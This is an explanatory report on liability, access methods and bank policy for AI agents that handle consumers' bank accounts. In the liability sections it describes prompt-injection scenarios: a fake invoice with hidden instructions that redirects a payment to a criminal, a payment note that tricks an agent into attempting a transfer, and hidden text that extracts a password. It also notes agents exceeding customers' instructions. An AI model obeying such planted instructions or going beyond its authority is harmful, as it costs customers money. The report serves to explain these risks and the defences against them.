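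The customer can still ask the payee to return the money or ask the agent's maker for compensation. If the wrong payee was a company the customer owed money to, the payment reduced a debt, but that benefit would further weaken any claim against the bank.

### A criminal tricks the agent

Now suppose the builder's invoice is a fake containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends the $2,000 to a criminal. Whether the bank must refund the customer is disputed.

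The customer can point to the CFPB's position on fraud. If a caller pretends to be from the bank and persuades a customer to read out a login code, the CFPB considers the caller's transfers unauthorised, because a deceived customer hasn't "furnished" anything. Likewise, a customer whose agent was used by a criminal never gave the criminal permission to take the money, and gained nothing from the payment. That customer could argue that the criminal initiated the payment through the agent.

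The bank can reply that the criminal never had the login. The agent had it with the customer's permission and made the payment. If a brother paying the customer's bills had believed the same fake invoice, the exclusion would apply and the customer would bear the loss. The CFPB's comment on fraud covers someone who "obtained the access device" by deception, and this criminal obtained only a payment.

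The bank's argument fits the present wording better, especially if the customer approved the transfer when the agent asked, because the bank could then say that the customer had authorised it.

The result would probably change if the hidden text made the agent reveal the password and the criminal then logged in to make the payment. The criminal would be a stranger using a stolen login, which Regulation E is meant to cover. A customer could therefore lose the same $2,000 to the same criminal through the same invoice, and be entitled to a refund only if the criminal took the password first. This distinction seems hard to justify, but Congress wrote the exclusion with people who lend out their cards in mind.

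### A thief steals the password from the agent's maker

In this case, a thief breaks into the computers of the company that supplies the agent and copies the customer's password. The thief takes $1,000 on day 1 and another $1,000 on day 5. The customer learns of the theft on day 1 but doesn't report it until day 8.

If a thief steals a customer's banking password from an AI company and uses it to move money, the transfers are unauthorised, because the customer gave the password to the company, not to the thief. The CFPB's FAQs describe nearly the same situation, in which a consumer shares account access information with a third party, such as a lender or merchant, and a fraudster hacks into that company's computers. The FAQs don't mention AI companies, but the third parties they list are only examples.

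Say that day 1 is a Monday. The day on which the customer learns of the theft doesn't count, so the two business days are Tuesday and Wednesday. The first $1,000 falls before the deadline and the second falls after it:

Before the deadline: the lesser of $50 and $1,000 = $50

After the deadline and before the report: $1,000

Total: $1,050, which the limit reduces to $500

Under Regulation E, the bank can charge the customer $500 and must refund $1,500. If the bank can't show that a report by Wednesday would have stopped Friday's theft, the customer owes only $50.

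The day of the week also matters, because Bank of America's business days are Monday to Friday, excluding bank holidays. If day 1 is a Thursday, the two business days are Friday and Monday, which is day 5. Both thefts then fall before the deadline, and the customer owes $50 in total. The result is the same if day 1 is a Friday.

A Bank of America customer should owe nothing, because the contract waives both charges for anyone who reports within 60 days after the statement. The email was therefore most misleading in this case.

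Same-day domestic wires are an exception. Under section 6.E of the agreement, Bank of America accepts responsibility for them only if it was negligent. The FBI found that account thieves tend to wire money out quickly, so the more generous rules may not cover some of the largest thefts.

A customer who keeps ignoring the bank's statements could also lose all the money stolen after the 60 days end, if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented the later theft.

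### The customer had already told the bank to stop the agent

If the agent makes a payment after the customer has told the bank that the agent is no longer authorised, the bank should bear the loss. The notice ends the exclusion, and the federal limits apply only to money taken before the customer gave notice. Bank of America's contract leads to the same result.

The customer has to tell the bank, and deleting the app or telling the agent to stop isn't enough. The customer can give notice in person, by phone or in writing, and a letter counts from the moment the customer posts it. Notice is valid even if the customer calls a different number from the one the bank specifies, as long as the method is reasonable.

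A customer can still bear the loss after withdrawing the agent's permission. If the agent then pays an electricity bill that the customer owed, the customer has benefited from the payment, so it may not count as unauthorised.

Under Regulation E, a bank can also have notice without hearing from the customer, once it becomes aware of circumstances that lead to a reasonable belief that an unauthorised transfer has happened or may happen. If a bank detects software making strange payments from an account and does nothing, the customer could argue that the bank already had notice. This argument is untested, and it fails if the customer's permission was still in effect. But it would give banks a legal reason to act on what they detect.

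### Why small businesses have less protection

Regulation E covers only accounts that people open mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It doesn't protect a café or a one-person design firm with a business account, and Bank of America counts sole proprietors as small businesses.

The bank uses this freedom to limit its liability to small businesses. Under section 9.A, it owes a business nothing for unauthorised payments made with the business's password before the business reports a problem and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act. Under section 9.B, the business accepts that the bank's security procedures are "commercially reasonable", a standard from state commercial law, and agrees to be bound by instructions that pass them, "whether authorized or unauthorized".

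If the thief with the stolen password had taken the two sums of $1,000 from a business account, the business would bear the full $2,000 under these terms because it reported the theft only on day 8, while a consumer with the same bank would bear none. The difference matters for AI agents because a small business might want to hand them chores such as paying suppliers and chasing invoices.

### Is an AI agent a "person"?

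The definition of an unauthorised transfer and its exclusion both refer to a "person". According to the copy of the regulation on Lexaris, a legal database, a person is a natural person or an organisation, such as a corporation, partnership or trust. Software does not meet this definition, but the companies that supply agents do, because they are corporations.

A customer who argues that an AI agent isn't a person may defeat both the bank's defence and their own claim. If the agent isn't a person, the exclusion for transfers initiated by a person who received the password doesn't apply. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a "person other than the consumer" initiated it, and the agent wouldn't meet that requirement.

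Who bears the loss may depend largely on how the agent works. Meta stores a Muse user's login on a remote machine it operates, so it's natural to say the customer furnished the login to Meta. OpenClaw runs on the user's own device, and no company needs to hold the login. If OpenClaw makes a mistake, the customer seems to be the only person involved and would bear the loss.

The customer has a stronger case if a criminal misleads OpenClaw, though, because the criminal is then the only other person involved. One of the CFPB's examples of an unauthorised transfer is a fraudster who hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to send money. The customer could argue that hidden text took over the agent in much the same way. A court might not accept the comparison, because the criminal only wrote the text and the agent acted on it.

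### Could the agent's maker owe the refund?

Regulation E can also apply to companies that aren't banks. A company counts as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. It must then investigate and correct errors, even if another company holds the money.

A customer could argue that the login for an AI agent is an access device, because anyone who has it can tell the agent to pay from a bank account. The maker would presumably reply that it supplies general-purpose software and that the access device is the password the bank issued. An agent sold by its maker as a way to pay bills would fit the definition better than one that only operates websites, which fits it poorly.

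If an agent's maker did qualify as a "service provider" under Regulation E, the bank might have fewer duties to resolve errors. The special rules for service providers apply to companies that let consumers reach their accounts but have no agreement with the consumers' bank. In October, Bank of America was writing liability rules with agent developers. Depending on its terms, such an agreement could take a developer out of the special rules and leave the bank with its full responsibilities to the customer.

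By contrast, Google's and Anthropic's published rules hold users responsible for payments that their agents make. Such terms mainly make it harder to bring a claim against the maker. They can't reduce what a bank owes after a theft. The Act's ban on waivers covers a consumer's agreement with any other person, so it would also apply to a maker that had duties under it.

A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The attorney spoke during a discussion at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks.

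There is a good argument for making an agent's maker bear the loss, since the maker can do the most to prevent mistakes. A company that had to pay for each mistake would have more reason to keep improving its agent. But a small maker might be unable to pay, and an open-source agent may have no company behind it. Makers might also respond by banning payments altogether, as Anthropic did in Chrome.

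### Does the CFPB's guidance still stand?

The CFPB's FAQs are the clearest support for customers whose login a thief obtained by hacking or deception. But they are guidance, and the bureau has been withdrawing guidance under new leadership. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, counts nearly 70 documents revoked in May 2025 alone.

The FAQs are probably still in effect. They were still on the CFPB's website in late June 2026, but the tracker doesn't list them among either the withdrawn documents or the remaining ones.

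Withdrawing the CFPB's 2021 answers on fraud would do less harm than it might seem to. The official commentary on Regulation E also contains the rule that a transfer is unauthorised if someone obtained the login from the consumer by fraud. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) wrote that the answers affirmed and clarified what the commentary already provided. A transfer made by a thief who hacks an AI company meets the basic definition of an unauthorised transfer anyway, because the consumer never gave that thief the login.

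Enforcement is a bigger worry, because a customer's rights may be unchanged while the CFPB, the federal agency responsible for them, does less to protect them. The documents the CFPB withdrew in May 2025 included a circular on "unlawful and unenforceable contract terms", which would have been directly relevant to banks' new clauses on agents. Two months earlier, the agency had dropped its case against Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and the operator of the Zelle payment network.

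### How a dispute would proceed

A customer who reports a problem to Bank of America should have a decision within 10 business days. The bank can take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed amount to the account in the meantime. It may withhold that credit if it asked for the complaint in writing and didn't receive it within 10 business days.

The bank's investigation of a disputed payment has to be reasonable. In a 2019 case, the CFPB faulted an institution for automatically rejecting claims if the customer had paid the same merchant before. A bank that automatically rejected every claim from someone who had once used an AI agent might draw the same criticism, because an earlier login by the agent doesn't prove that it made the disputed payment. The bank can't see the customer's conversation with the agent, so a customer who wants to show what they told the agent to do should save that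 conversation.

If the bank refuses, its contract requires arbitration for most disputes. The arbitrator's ruling is confidential and sets no precedent, so one customer's win on the meaning of "person" wouldn't settle the question for others. Customers can still go to small claims court. They could also opt out of arbitration within 60 days of first receiving the clause, but for those who received it when it took effect in May, that period ended before Meta launched Muse.

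Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported in early November that financial services lawyers expected agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. No court appears to have ruled yet on how Regulation E applies to an AI agent.

### Calls for a new rule

On 13 October, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase warned that responsibility for misuse "could shift" when customers give agents access, according to a summary on X reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026). The site took this as a signal that JPMorgan would push liability onto its customers. A paraphrase is weak evidence for that, and a chief executive can't change what federal law requires a bank to refund. Dimon's warning is accurate for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

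Sam Liccardo, a California member of the House of Representatives, wrote on Bluesky on 27 October that Congress must "determine who is liable when agents exceed their authority". His post linked to the Axios investigation and called for strict safety and accountability standards for agents with access to bank accounts. The family-member rule already assigns liability when the customer supplied the login, so Congress would have to decide whether to keep that rule for software.

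PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reported that lawmakers took up AI agents on 2 September, before the bank's warning, along with new forms of digital money and securities. It also reported that it was still unclear who is responsible when an agent moves money. By early December, Congress had not passed a law assigning losses from such transfers.

Federal banking agencies had kept AI agents outside their guidance. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general were urging Congress to take the opposite approach.

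On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair. The wording of such a policy could harm customers even if the bank would refund a theft when asked. A customer who believes they are responsible for every loss has little reason to call the bank, and under Regulation E a late call can increase the customer's loss.

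## How can an agent use an account without the password?

An AI assistant can read a bank account without the password if the customer logs in at the bank and the bank issues the assistant a limited key. By late 2026, several large assistants connected to US banks this way. Letting an agent make payments is harder. Some agents could buy things with substitute card numbers, but Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and others were restricting outside agents that tried to move money out of accounts.

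### Logging in at the bank

Suppose a Bank of America customer wants ChatGPT to sort a month's spending into categories. ChatGPT connects to US banks through Plaid, the data aggregator. A bank-authorised connection takes roughly these steps:

1. The customer opens the finance page in ChatGPT, chooses to connect an account and picks the bank from Plaid's list.

2. Plaid sends the customer's browser to the bank's own website or app, with a message identifying Plaid and the data it wants.

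3. The customer logs in there, entering a one-time code if the bank sends one. Neither Plaid nor OpenAI receives the password or the code.

4. The customer chooses which accounts to share, perhaps the checking account but not the joint savings account, and accepts the bank's terms.

5. The bank sends the browser back to Plaid with a short-lived code. Plaid swaps this code for an access token, and has to prove its own identity to do so.

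6. Plaid presents the token each time it asks for data. The bank checks whether the token is still valid and covers the request, then sends the data or refuses.

Step 5 keeps the access token out of the customer's browser, where malware might copy it. The bank's computers send the token directly to Plaid's. The browser carries a short-lived code instead, and a thief who copies the code can't exchange it for the token without Plaid's secret key.

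Plaid then gives the app its own token. FinContext, a service that supplies bank data to Claude and other assistants, says it encrypts and stores the "scoped, read-only access token" it receives from Plaid. "Scoped" means the token gives access only to what the customer agreed to share.

### When the permission ends

Under Bank of America's consent terms, permission to share data expires 365 days after the customer last consented, or sooner if the outside company goes 180 days without accessing the data. If a customer consents on 1 December 2026 and the app last fetches data on 10 January 2027, the permission ends on 9 July 2027. If the app keeps fetching data, the permission lasts until 1 December 2027, when the customer has to renew it.

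The 180-day limit does less about forgotten apps than it seems to, because it runs from the company's last data fetch, which may come long after the customer stopped opening the app. ChatGPT syncs connected accounts automatically, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, so someone who links an account, asks two questions and never returns will probably stay connected for the full year. A shared password is still worse, since it works until the customer changes it.

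Customers who don't want to wait can revoke access on the bank's website or app, under "Third Party Site Access" in the Security Center. The bank can also restrict a company's access at any time without notice.

Data already shared can remain after a customer revokes access, and how much the companies delete depends on where the customer disconnects. If the customer disconnects in ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced account data and Plaid deletes the data tied to that connection, both within 30 days. Old chats and "financial memories", the notes about goals and debts that ChatGPT keeps for later conversations, remain until the customer deletes them separately. If the customer deletes the account in Plaid's own portal, apps stop getting new data, but Plaid warns that this doesn't remove the data they already hold. Disconnecting in the app is therefore more thorough, and the customer can check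 the bank's list to confirm that it worked.

### Three kinds of access

| | Shared password | Read-only access | Payment permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service can see | Everything the customer can see | The accounts and kinds of data the customer agreed to share | Whatever the payment needs, such as an account number or a substitute card number |
| What it can do | Nearly everything the customer can do | Nothing in the account | Pay, within any limits attached to the permission |
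| How access ends | The customer changes the password | The customer revokes it, or it expires | The customer cancels it with the company that holds it |
| What a breach exposes | The login, and so the money | Balances and past transactions | Payment details, which may or may not work elsewhere |

The payment column covers a wide range of methods, one of which is described in an older Google Pay help page. If a customer linked an account to track spending, Google received transactions and the balance from Plaid. If the customer linked it to make payments, Google received the routing and account numbers, which are printed on cheques. These numbers give much less access than a password, but they can be enough to start a withdrawal, and they don't expire after a year.

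An app may still be authorised to take payments after it loses access to a customer's data. Plaid also warns that deleting an account in its portal doesn't remove this authorisation, so the customer may still need to cancel the payments with the app's maker.

### "Only look at my spending"

A customer who gives an agent the password might add an instruction such as "only look at my spending, don't move anything". Only the AI model receives that instruction. The bank sees a login with the right password, which allows transfers. If the agent requests a transfer, the bank has no record of the customer's restriction to check it against.

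The agent will usually follow the customer's instructions, but it may misread them or follow text hidden on a web page instead, and the customer would probably bear any loss.

With a read-only token, the bank's software enforces the limit. Suppose someone sends the customer a one-cent payment with a note that tricks the model into trying to send $500 to a stranger. The token doesn't cover payments, so the bank refuses the transfer.

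But the bank enforces only the limits it built into the token. A customer can normally leave out a whole account, but can't share the grocery payments in a checking account while hiding the payments to a clinic. If the customer tells the agent to look only at groceries, that limit again depends on the model following the instruction.

### What read-only access leaves exposed

When a customer connects an account, Claude receives the bank's name and the account's name, type, last four digits, balance and credit limit, along with up to two years of transactions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026). Those transactions can reveal the customer's employer, landlord, doctor and religion. Once the data leaves the bank, the customer's agreements with Plaid and the app govern its use, and Bank of America disclaims responsibility for what either does with it.

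The privacy rules can differ even within one assistant. Anthropic doesn't train its models on conversations in Claude's Personal Finance hub, but the user's ordinary privacy settings apply to anything shared elsewhere in Claude, such as a bank statement pasted into a normal chat. OpenAI applies the user's general ChatGPT training setting to finance chats too.

A thief can't withdraw money with a stolen transaction history, but could use it in the phone calls that the FBI describes. A caller who mentions last Tuesday's payment to the dentist sounds much more like the bank.

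"Read-only" describes only the connection to the account. ChatGPT can't pay a bill through its finance feature, but it might be able to pay one through its cloud browser if the user signs in to a website there. A customer who links an account safely and later types the password into the agent's browser loses most of the protection.

Some connections that look bank-authorised may involve a stored password. In *Manage your accounts linked with Plaid (US only)*, another Google Pay help page, Google tells users that Plaid "collects and uses your financial institution login info". In its troubleshooting advice, OpenAI tells people who get a username error to try again in Plaid without a password manager, and adds that Plaid may treat passwords as case-sensitive even where the bank does not. This suggests that some customers enter their bank password in Plaid rather than on the bank's own page.

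Plaid connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and the smaller ones are the least likely to have built their own connections. Anthropic promises that Claude doesn't ask for or see the bank password, which is true whether the customer types it at the bank or into Plaid. The customer can tell where they are typing it by checking whether the bank's website or app has opened before the password box appears. Bank of America customers can also check the bank's list of connected services afterwards. If a service they use is missing, the bank is still working on a secure connection with it, so the service may well be using their password.

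### Which assistants connect to US banks?

OpenAI was one of the first large AI companies to let users connect their financial accounts to an assistant. It released a preview of the feature in ChatGPT to US customers on its Pro plan on 15 May and extended it to the Plus plan on 25 June (OpenAI, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). By mid-November, people on the free plan could use it too. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers, and it can't move money, pay bills, trade or change account settings. Users can separately connect their credit report through Experian, a credit bureau.

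On 5 November, nine days after TechCrunch reported on the Bank of America email, Anthropic released a read-only beta of Claude Personal Finance to US subscribers on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Claude can't see investment holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). In *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, Keverenge (2026) contrasted the banks' warnings with AI companies' new ways into accounts. The beta is consistent with Bank of America's warning because users don't give Anthropic their banking passwords.

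Perplexity, an AI search company, started with links to brokerage accounts and now offers read-only links to bank accounts, credit cards and loans, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Uses Plaid to Personalize Financial Insights*. Meta's Muse can read balances, transactions, investments and mortgages. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet, a narrower source than a link to the bank.

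ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Muse all use Plaid. Customers therefore don't have to trust a different aggregator for each assistant, but one serious failure at Plaid could affect users of all four.

Smaller companies also offer connections. Anthropic's *Era Context*, a listing in Claude's directory of add-ons, describes a personal finance service with tools for connecting a bank account, checking balances and forecasting spending. The service also has a tool for upgrading the user's plan, which apparently lets the model spend the user's money as well as monitor it. With each such service, another company holds the customer's data.

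A request to link a bank account may also come from a business's own chatbot. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra's AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) reported that agents built by Sierra can ask for permission during a conversation, for example when a customer wants to refinance a loan. This is convenient and safer than asking for a password, but it also gets people used to chat windows asking them to log in to their bank, a request criminals could copy.

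The assistants' answers can still be wrong. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100 on the company's own test of difficult personal finance tasks, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade ChatGPT's performance. OpenAI has released better models since, but errors can also come from the data. A spending total may count a transfer between the customer's own accounts as spending, or leave out a card that the customer never linked. In Anthropic's launch example, Claude tells a user that $1,393.22 will be left before payday. If Claude had missed a bill, someone who relied on that number could overdraw the account even though the agent never moved any money.

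### Paying with a substitute card number

Visa, Mastercard and several technology companies are building ways for agents to pay without a bank login. Most use a payment token, which is a substitute for a card number. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with an access token. The card network keeps a private record of which card each payment token represents, and can restrict the token to one device, shop or agent.

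Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120. The customer registers a card once, and the bank that issued it confirms the customer's identity, perhaps with a one-time code. The card network then creates a payment token that only this agent can use and that gives it no access to the customer's savings. When the agent finds the shoes, it gives the shop the token, and the network and the bank check the purchase before approving it. A thief who copies the token from the shop can't use it elsewhere, and the customer can cancel it without replacing the card.

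Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of the cards customers have already chosen, which would preserve their rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Mastercard has an interest in this because it earns nothing if an agent pays by bank transfer. Customers also benefit, because they can dispute a bad credit card purchase while their money stays in their checking account.

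Visa's scheme is already in use. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in late October that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners "in production", or past testing, and expected that number to double in the coming months. Visa was still preparing banks and merchants to accept agents. The number of partners doesn't show how many purchases agents have made or how many went wrong.

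Mastercard's projects are at different stages. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026), published on 17 September, reported that Mastercard was due to introduce an agent payment option that week with Alchemy, a blockchain company. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, later described a broad partnership with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). The partnership may lead to a service for ChatGPT's users, but the announcement doesn't mean they can use one yet.

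### Signed instructions and approval by phone

A payment token limits how an agent can pay, but it doesn't show what the customer wanted. In the PYMNTS interview *Mastercard's Sherri Haymond on Letting AI Shop While Consumers Stay in Charge* (2026), Haymond described software that carries a customer's instructions from the product search towards payment. If the customer also signs those instructions digitally, the shop and the bank can check that nobody has altered them.

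Google's scheme from autumn 2025 keeps separate signed records of the customer's request and the final basket. In the shoe example, the first record would contain the product and the $120 limit. If the agent paid $140, the customer would have good evidence in a dispute. Like the signed permission for an electricity bill, the record doesn't protect against a bad choice within the limit, such as an ugly pair for $115. It also doesn't help if the agent wrote the instruction wrongly and the customer signed it without reading it.

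Customers can approve the final basket themselves, which is safer but less convenient. If an agent asks for approval in its own chat, the customer is relying on the agent's description of the payment. Approving on a separate device can avoid this. At its 2026 I/O conference, Google introduced a feature that lets someone using Chrome on a computer approve a web purchase on an Android phone with a fingerprint or another biometric check, according to PYMNTS's *Google's Agentic Wallet*. An agent running in the browser can't supply the fingerprint, and if the phone gets the shop's name and the amount from the payment system, the agent can't misdescribe them.

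Asking the customer to approve the payment on a phone would still not have caught the plumber's fake invoice, because only the account number was wrong. A person who approves ten small purchases a day may also stop reading the requests.

### Paying from a bank account

Card schemes suit shopping and could let an agent pay some household bills, since many utilities take cards, but they are much less useful for rent, mortgages and transfers to friends. For those, an agent needs permission to take money from a bank account, and as of early December the large US banks offered outside agents little. JPMorgan's refusal applied to "unvetted" agents, as PYMNTS put it, so the bank could still allow approved ones later. Robinhood had let customers' agents trade shares and make card purchases since May, so a financial company can give agents access if it accepts the risk.

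*Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported on 23 September that Bank of America had joined Capital One and other large banks in publishing principles for purchases by AI agents, while payment companies were already going ahead with the technology. The principles don't give customers a way to connect an agent to their accounts, but they suggest that the bank expects outside agents to make payments eventually.

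Until then, customers can cap their losses by giving an agent access only to a prepaid card or a separate account with a small balance. The separate account should be at another bank, because Bank of America puts all of a customer's eligible accounts under one login.

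## Are the banks protecting customers or their deposits, and may they shut agents out?

Banks would have good reason to discourage password sharing even if AI agents posed no threat to their profits. Their limits on payments by outside agents are harder to judge, because those limits also keep low-interest deposits at the banks. In early December 2026, US law did little to prevent such limits. A court had suspended the federal rule on sharing customers' data, and the rule would not have required banks to carry out agents' payments even if it had been in force.

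### What idle deposits are worth

Checking accounts pay a national average of 0.1% interest, so a customer who leaves money in one is lending it to the bank almost for free. The bank lends or invests the money at a higher rate and keeps the difference. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a post from the investment firm's daily newsletter, warned that Muse and similar assistants could soon move household cash automatically into accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%.

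Albu, describing the report by Apollo's chief economist, gave the amounts at stake. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. The arithmetic is right, apart from rounding:

$1.6 trillion × 0.03 = $48 billion

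The comparison with earnings may overstate the loss. Banks can deduct interest, so at the 21% federal corporate tax rate, $47 billion in interest would reduce after-tax profit by about $37 billion. If the earnings figure is after tax, the banks would still lose more than a third of their profit.

The $47 billion is also a worst case, because it assumes the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, including next week's rent and the cash that businesses keep for wages. If agents forced them to pay it on a tenth of the money, the cost would be $4.7 billion. *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarises Apollo's argument as being that banks could lose much of their cheap funding if *every* household used an agent this way, which is the argument's main condition. Apollo has an interest too, since it sells investments that compete with bank deposits for people's savings.

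Any money the banks paid out would go to their depositors, so much of what threatens the banks could benefit their customers.

### What a customer could gain

A customer with $10,000 idle earns $10 a year at 0.1%. The same money would earn $330 at 3.3% or $500 at 5.0%, a gain of $320 to $490 a year before tax.

Many people have much less than that. MarketBeat reported that households in the lowest quarter by income tend to have just over $1,000 in checking and savings, while the median for the highest quarter is above $8,000. On $1,000, the gain would be $32 to $49.

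An agent would also have to leave enough money in checking for bills. If it kept $2,500 of the $10,000 there, the gain would fall to between $240 and $368. If it left too little to pay a bill, a $35 late fee would exceed a month's gain at the lower rate.

Customers can get most of this money without an agent by opening a better-paying savings account and setting up a monthly transfer, but few bother.

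### Sleepy depositors

*Bank Competition and Inattentive Depositors*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study by Mark Egan, Ali Hortaçsu and three co-authors on "sleepy" deposits. In a given year, fewer than 15% of active checking and savings accounts were new. People rarely switch banks even when a better option appears, which lets banks pay lower rates.

Some bankers expect this to continue. Citizens, a regional bank, told investors that its average customer in low-cost retail accounts keeps about $3,500 in everyday checking, according to Banking Dive. Brendan Coughlin, a Citizens executive, doubted that people seeking higher returns would bother with such sums. He also pointed out that direct banks, which have no branches, have consistently matched or beaten regional banks' rates, yet their share of US deposits has stayed at about 12% to 13%. Wells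 Fargo's chief financial officer, Mike Santomassimo, said clients already had plenty of opportunity to do more with their cash.

The direct banks' record shows that most people don't move their money for a better rate alone. But it is a poor guide to what would happen with agents, which remove the effort that seems to keep people from moving it. The point about small balances is stronger, because a customer with $3,500 could gain at most about $170 a year, even by leaving nothing in checking for bills.

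Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thought Apollo's economist might be premature, but only slightly. Abbott, in *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*, expected that customers would soon be able to ask an agent to optimise their idle cash. Abbott works for the consulting firm Accenture, which has a business interest in persuading banks to prepare.

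### The banks' reasons

Banks defend their restrictions mainly by citing fraud, money that customers can't trace, and uncertainty over who is liable. Albu reported that JPMorgan warned there could be thousands of rogue agents.

When an agent makes a mistake, the customer will probably bear the loss, as the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has suggested. That weakens the liability argument in such cases. But banks still have to investigate disputes and refund thefts, and a customer who loses $2,000 may blame the bank whatever the law says.

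Another argument is that banks fund loans with cheap deposits, so borrowers would be hurt if banks lost those deposits. But if an agent moves money to a savings account at another bank, that bank can lend it. The banks that lose deposits would pay more for funding and might charge more for loans, though borrowers as a whole could lose much less than those banks do.

The risk would be more serious if many agents moved money at once. Agents built on the same model might react to the same news within minutes, and a bank that has lent out its deposits can't repay them all in a day. Regulators have good reason to worry about this, but it isn't evidence that any one customer is safer keeping money in an account that earns 0.1%.

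Albu also reported the clearest evidence that banks were thinking about their deposits. US lenders had been telling regulators that agents could move idle money into better-paying products, while executives at Citizens and Wells Fargo were playing down the threat. Albu didn't name the lenders, so they may be different banks. But bankers have a reason to reassure investors about profits and to stress the danger when they want regulators' support.

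### The case against the limits

Banks could also keep deposits by competing for them. Albu cites a senior partner at the consulting firm Simon-Kucher who told the Financial Times that banks will need to give customers reasons to stay, such as loyalty programmes linked to loan rates.

*The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by the research organisation FinRegLab, suggests that personal financial agents could help households manage daily finances and build long-term security, though it also raises questions about how to protect users. People with little time to compare accounts might benefit most, provided the agent works for them and not for a company that pays it to recommend products.

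Banks have more to lose than low-interest deposits. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* argues that agents threaten banks' control of their relationships with customers. A customer who asks an agent to find a car loan may never open the bank's app, so the bank loses its chance to offer one. Earlier financial apps took data and some business from banks, but mostly left the main checking account alone.

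### What each motive predicts

Bank of America's email would make sense whether the bank wanted to prevent fraud or keep deposits, so other decisions are better evidence of its motive.

| Decision | A bank worried about fraud | A bank worried about deposits | Large US banks by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage password sharing | Would do it | Would do it | Did it |
| Allow read-only links | Would allow them | Would be reluctant, since an agent that sees idle cash can suggest moving it | Mostly allowed them or were moving that way |
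| Allow small bill payments through a secure link | Would allow them after testing | Would allow them, since that money leaves anyway | Offered outside agents little |
| Allow transfers to the customer's own savings account elsewhere | Would allow them early, if the account is well established | Would allow them last | Offered outside agents little |

Banks resisted password sharing long before AI agents. As recently as November 2025, Wells Fargo and PNC told the aggregator Trustly to stop scraping their customers' accounts, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*. Banks also accept read-only links, which is hard to explain if they care only about deposits.

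The refusal to accept payments, even through a secure link, is easier to explain as an effort to keep deposits than as an effort to protect customers. But a bank might also refuse because it hasn't finished building the link. Several executives told Mills that banks needed to find a middle ground because customers would want to use agents.

The last row of the table is the best test of whether the bank is protecting customers or its deposits. A thief gains little by moving money into a savings account that the customer has held for years at another bank, but Bank of America loses the deposit. If it eventually lets agents pay electricity bills but not make that transfer, security will be a poor explanation for the restriction.

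Blocking agents can only slow the loss of deposits, because a customer can open a savings account at another bank and ask that bank to pull the money across using the account and routing numbers.

### A right to data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress meant "agent" in the legal sense of someone authorised to act for another person. Software doesn't qualify just because it is called an agent, but a company that supplies an AI agent could argue that it is the customer's representative.

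The CFPB's 2024 rule set detailed duties to implement this right. Banks had to build ways to share data with third parties that a customer authorised, and generally couldn't charge for doing so. The third parties had to tell customers what data they were collecting and accept obligations on how they handled it.

In August 2025 the bureau reopened the question of who can be a "representative", as PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees* reported. It could limit the term to companies with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the customer's interests first. That could stop many AI assistants from even reading balances. Two Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, urged the bureau to let customers authorise companies with or without such a duty, according to the law firm Orrick (2025).

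The right covers information, not payments. Under the 2024 rule, that information includes account and routing numbers, or substitutes for them, which an app can use to request a withdrawal. But the rule doesn't require a bank to let an agent log in and make a transfer. It also allows a bank to refuse access on reasonable security grounds. Even in full force, the rule would help ChatGPT read a balance much more than it would help Muse pay a bill.

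### The rule is on hold

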